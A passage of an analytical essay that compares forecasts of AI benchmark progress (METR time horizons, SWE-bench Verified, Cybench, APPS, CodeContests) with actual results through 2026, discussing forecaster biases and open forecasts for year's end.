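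Luck also matters with so few problems. A model that can solve 14% of such problems in the long run would solve five or more out of 15 about 5% of the time. A lucky result becomes more likely if several models take the test and only the best result counts. The experts may therefore have judged the models' ability better than they predicted the record. But since the forecast was for the record, a forecaster should have allowed for the small test set by giving more probability to high scores.

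#### Forecasts of METR's 80% time horizon

The panel also underestimated how quickly METR's 80% horizon would grow in 2026. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May. The longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecasts for the end of the year were 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among members of the public.

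On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. This record exceeded the public's forecast and was about 10% below the experts' median forecast, with more than seven months left in the forecast period.

Starting from 1.5 hours on 20 April, METR's long-run doubling time of seven months gives almost exactly the experts' median of 3.4 hours. The faster doubling time of about four months that several forecasters were using by then gives 6.4 hours. The experts didn't necessarily arrive at their forecasts by extending the older seven-month trend.

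The outcome isn't final, because a faulty measurement could still lower the record and METR might publish few new results before the deadline. The panel's forecasts for a horizon of 8 hours are further off. The median expert expected that horizon by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the median member of the public by 2037.

### Questions that run for years

The oldest open forecast, on Metaculus since 2021, is for when an AI system will solve over 80% of the hardest APPS problems on its first try. In September 2025, the median answer from 141 forecasters was 12 May 2027. The lower quartile was 10 September 2025, so the forecasters thought there was a fair chance that a system could already do this or soon would. The upper quartile was March 2030.

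That range of four and a half years probably reflects doubt about whether anyone will test a capable system on APPS as much as doubt about when systems will be capable enough. Developers now announce scores on newer benchmarks, and the question can't be resolved by a system that nobody runs on APPS. The benchmark's weak tests make the threshold easier to reach, but they also make APPS less attractive for demonstrating a new model.

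Manifold's market on CodeContests is about when a single model will solve at least 90% of the problems with ten submissions per problem. In December 2025, its prices implied a 36% chance that this would happen in 2025, 20% for 2026 and 18% for the following five years. The implied chance for years before 2025 was still 17% in total, although no such result had settled the market. One trader had called the option for the earliest years free money and suggested that people had forgotten about the market. With only nine traders, nobody had much reason to correct the prices, so they are poor evidence of what informed forecasters believed.

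#### The 2022 bet

In 2022 Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu offered to bet against people who expected human-level AI soon, and listed milestones for 2026 and 2030. The programming milestone used the same threshold as the Metaculus question on APPS. The training milestone required a credible estimate that a developer had trained a single model with more than $10^{30}$ FLOP, or with hardware that would cost \$1 billion, adjusted for inflation, from competing cloud companies.

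Public evidence does not clearly show that either milestone has been reached. The APPS question was still open on Metaculus in September 2025. Grok 4's estimated training cost of half a billion dollars is below the \$1 billion threshold. In early 2026, the AI Futures Project thought that no leading company had done a training run much larger than the one for GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, but it stressed that this was very uncertain. A secret run could have cost more than \$1 billion without there being a credible estimate of its cost, which the bet requires.

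The list also included a gold medal in the International Mathematical Olympiad under the rules of a separate challenge. AI systems reached gold-medal scores in 2025, though not necessarily under those rules. A reader who sided with Barnett and Besiroglu had predicted that AI would reach neither this milestone nor the programming one by 2026, or even by 2030. The maths prediction now looks badly wrong, even if the systems didn't meet the challenge's exact rules. The programming prediction hasn't failed, partly because researchers lost interest in the benchmark.

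### Do forecasters overshoot near the ceiling?

Forecasters overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified, where the record had already reached about 72%, and underestimated it on Cybench, OSWorld and LiveCodeBench Pro, where the record started at 35% or lower. If this pattern holds generally, a forecaster should predict less than the consensus for nearly solved benchmarks and more than it for hard ones.

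There is little independent evidence that forecasts tend to overshoot when scores are near the ceiling. The survey, the Harvard group, AI 2027, the commenter's straight line and the curve of Pimpale and colleagues were all too high, but they all predicted the same record during 2025. Most of the forecasters also knew about o3 and had seen the same rapid rise in scores. A single slow year made all of them wrong, so together they provide little more evidence than one forecast would. The Forecasting Research Institute reports the opposite error on three older tests, with experts and superforecasters underestimating progress on MATH (maths), MMLU (general knowledge) and QuaLITY (reading).

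The evidence that forecasters underestimate progress on hard benchmarks is somewhat stronger because it comes from three different tests, Cybench, OSWorld and LiveCodeBench Pro, although two of the three results are from the same survey. FrontierMath and RE-Bench were also hard and fairly new, and the median forecasts for both were close to the actual results. The direction of the error also depends on the forecaster. Cotra writes that she overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark in the survey except FrontierMath, so she must have been too high even on Cybench, where the median forecast was 20 points too low.

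Some of this pattern also arises because percentages are limited to between 0 and 100. A forecast of 88% can be too low by at most 12 points but too high by as many as 88, while a forecast of 14% can be too high by at most 14 points but too low by as many as 86. Even an unbiased forecaster will therefore tend to make their largest errors by overestimating when the forecast is high and underestimating when it is low. In logits, which have no such limits, the Harvard group's error of 1.34 is larger than the survey's error of 1.03 on Cybench, although it is smaller in percentage points.

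Measuring gains in logits also explains the survey's errors better. The median forecast implied a gain of 1.06 logits on SWE-bench Verified, measured from o3's score, and 1.11 on Cybench. The actual gains were 0.51 and 2.14. Respondents expected nearly the same improvement on both benchmarks, but Cybench scores improved about four times as much. The smaller gain on SWE-bench Verified could not have been predicted just from its scores being closer to the ceiling, because they rose by more than 2 logits in the year to July 2026.

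The deadline matters just as much. If the survey had asked about April 2026, the median of 88% would have been 6 points too low instead of 7 points too high. Forecasts for the same period also seem to miss in the same direction. Cotra and the AI Futures Project both overestimated 2025 scores on SWE-bench Verified, and both found that AI programming advanced faster in early 2026 than they had expected. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and his colleague Eli Lifland shortened his to 4.5.

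*2025 in AI predictions* (Taylor, 2025) collected public predictions about 2025 made outside surveys and found that most had overestimated AI progress. One person had expected 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard set of academic questions, but the best score Taylor found was 37.2%. Taylor warns that people who expect a lot of progress are more likely to make striking predictions about the near future. Surveys and panels reduce this bias by asking everyone the same questions, but they don't remove it, because people who follow AI closely are more likely to answer.

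The evidence supports giving each benchmark a wide range of possible gains, but it is too thin to justify a fixed correction near the ceiling. The survey's respondents allowed for such a range reasonably well when they gave intervals. A reader who saw only the medians would have missed that range and might have mistaken agreement on 88% for confidence that the score would be close to 88%.

### Open forecasts for the end of 2026

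In January 2026, AI Digest and the AI Futures Project ran a new survey, which closed on the 25th. It included questions about benchmarks, revenue, public opinion and how much AI speeds up research, and one about how fast METR's time horizon will double during the year. Manifold hosts a copy of the time horizon question. Cotra published her own forecasts for 2026 on her blog.

| Forecaster | Quantity at the end of 2026 | Forecast | Latest result |
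|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, January | METR's 50% horizon | 24 hours | At least 16 hours (Claude Mythos Preview, May) |
| Cotra, January | Epoch Capabilities Index | 169 | 166 (GPT-6 Astra, September) |
| Manifold traders, March | Doubling time of METR's horizon | 3.5–4 months | 3.7 months, using data up to Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Experts, April–May | METR's 80% horizon | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours (Claude Mythos Preview, May) |
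| Superforecasters, April–May | METR's 80% horizon | 3.5 hours | 3.1 hours (Claude Mythos Preview, May) |

Cotra's forecast for the index follows its recent trend. The record was 154 in January and had been rising by 15.5 points a year, which would bring it to about 169 by the end of the year. To reach the forecast, the record has to rise another three points in the last four months of the year, slightly less than the trend would add.

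She abandoned her forecast for the 50% horizon within two months. When she made it, Claude Opus 4.5 held the record at 4 hours and 49 minutes. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December, but she forecast 24 because progress seemed to have sped up, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours. Then METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months after Opus 4.5.

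In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), Cotra, who had since joined METR, guesses that the true horizon will exceed 100 hours by the end of the year. She finds Opus 4.6's results on METR's 19 longest software tasks more persuasive than the 12-hour estimate, whose 95% interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. Each of those tasks would take a person more than 8 hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. AI agents had also written a web browser and a compiler from very precise instructions, work that would take a person weeks or months.

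Cotra's revised forecast may be impossible to check, because METR has too few long tasks and she doubted that her colleagues could build enough new ones in time. She also questioned whether the measure still makes sense for tasks longer than a few weeks. People can divide a month-long software project into pieces and work on them in parallel, so an AI system that reliably completes 80-hour tasks might be able to handle much larger projects one piece at a time. But she didn't expect this to work completely, because dividing up a large project well may itself be a long task.

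By August, Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) estimated that AI systems were reaching milestones 30–50% faster than its author had predicted in January. The milestones ranged from playing video games to organising a wedding, and none was a standard programming test. Progress in maths was far ahead of her forecasts, while logistics and video were roughly on schedule. She had chosen milestones that were easy to specify, and such tasks are also easier for AI systems, so the result may exaggerate how fast AI is advancing in general.

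AI 2027 implies much faster growth in the time horizon than any of the forecasts in the table. A central trajectory from the scenario's original model reaches an 80% horizon of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. To get there from the 3.1 hours that METR reported in May, the horizon would have to double about every six weeks. The AI Futures Project presents this as a pace against which to compare actual progress, and its staff now expect slower progress than the scenario described.

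Forecasts about long tasks also need to specify a success rate. Taylor's list includes a prediction by the AI researcher Julian Schrittwieser that models would be able to work autonomously for an eight-hour day by mid-2026. Opus 4.6 had passed that mark by February at a 50% success rate, but the best figure at an 80% success rate was still about three hours in May.

In March, traders in the Manifold market *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* gave a 70% chance that the doubling time would be under four and a half months. They gave 18% to less than three months and 5% to more than seven. The resolver will fit a line to the logarithms of the horizons of all models that set a record in the year before the latest record-holder appeared. This reduces the effect of one unusual measurement, but a high record in late 2025 makes growth in 2026 look slower.

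The rules keep the 2025 survey's limits on pass@k and cost, and they allow a new set of tasks if METR releases a comparable one. METR may still be unable to measure the best models. One trader calculated that if METR had published nothing after Opus 4.6, the question would have resolved at 3.7 months, using only models released by February. Lifland makes the final decision on how the survey's questions resolve, and he can include models that METR tests after the year ends.
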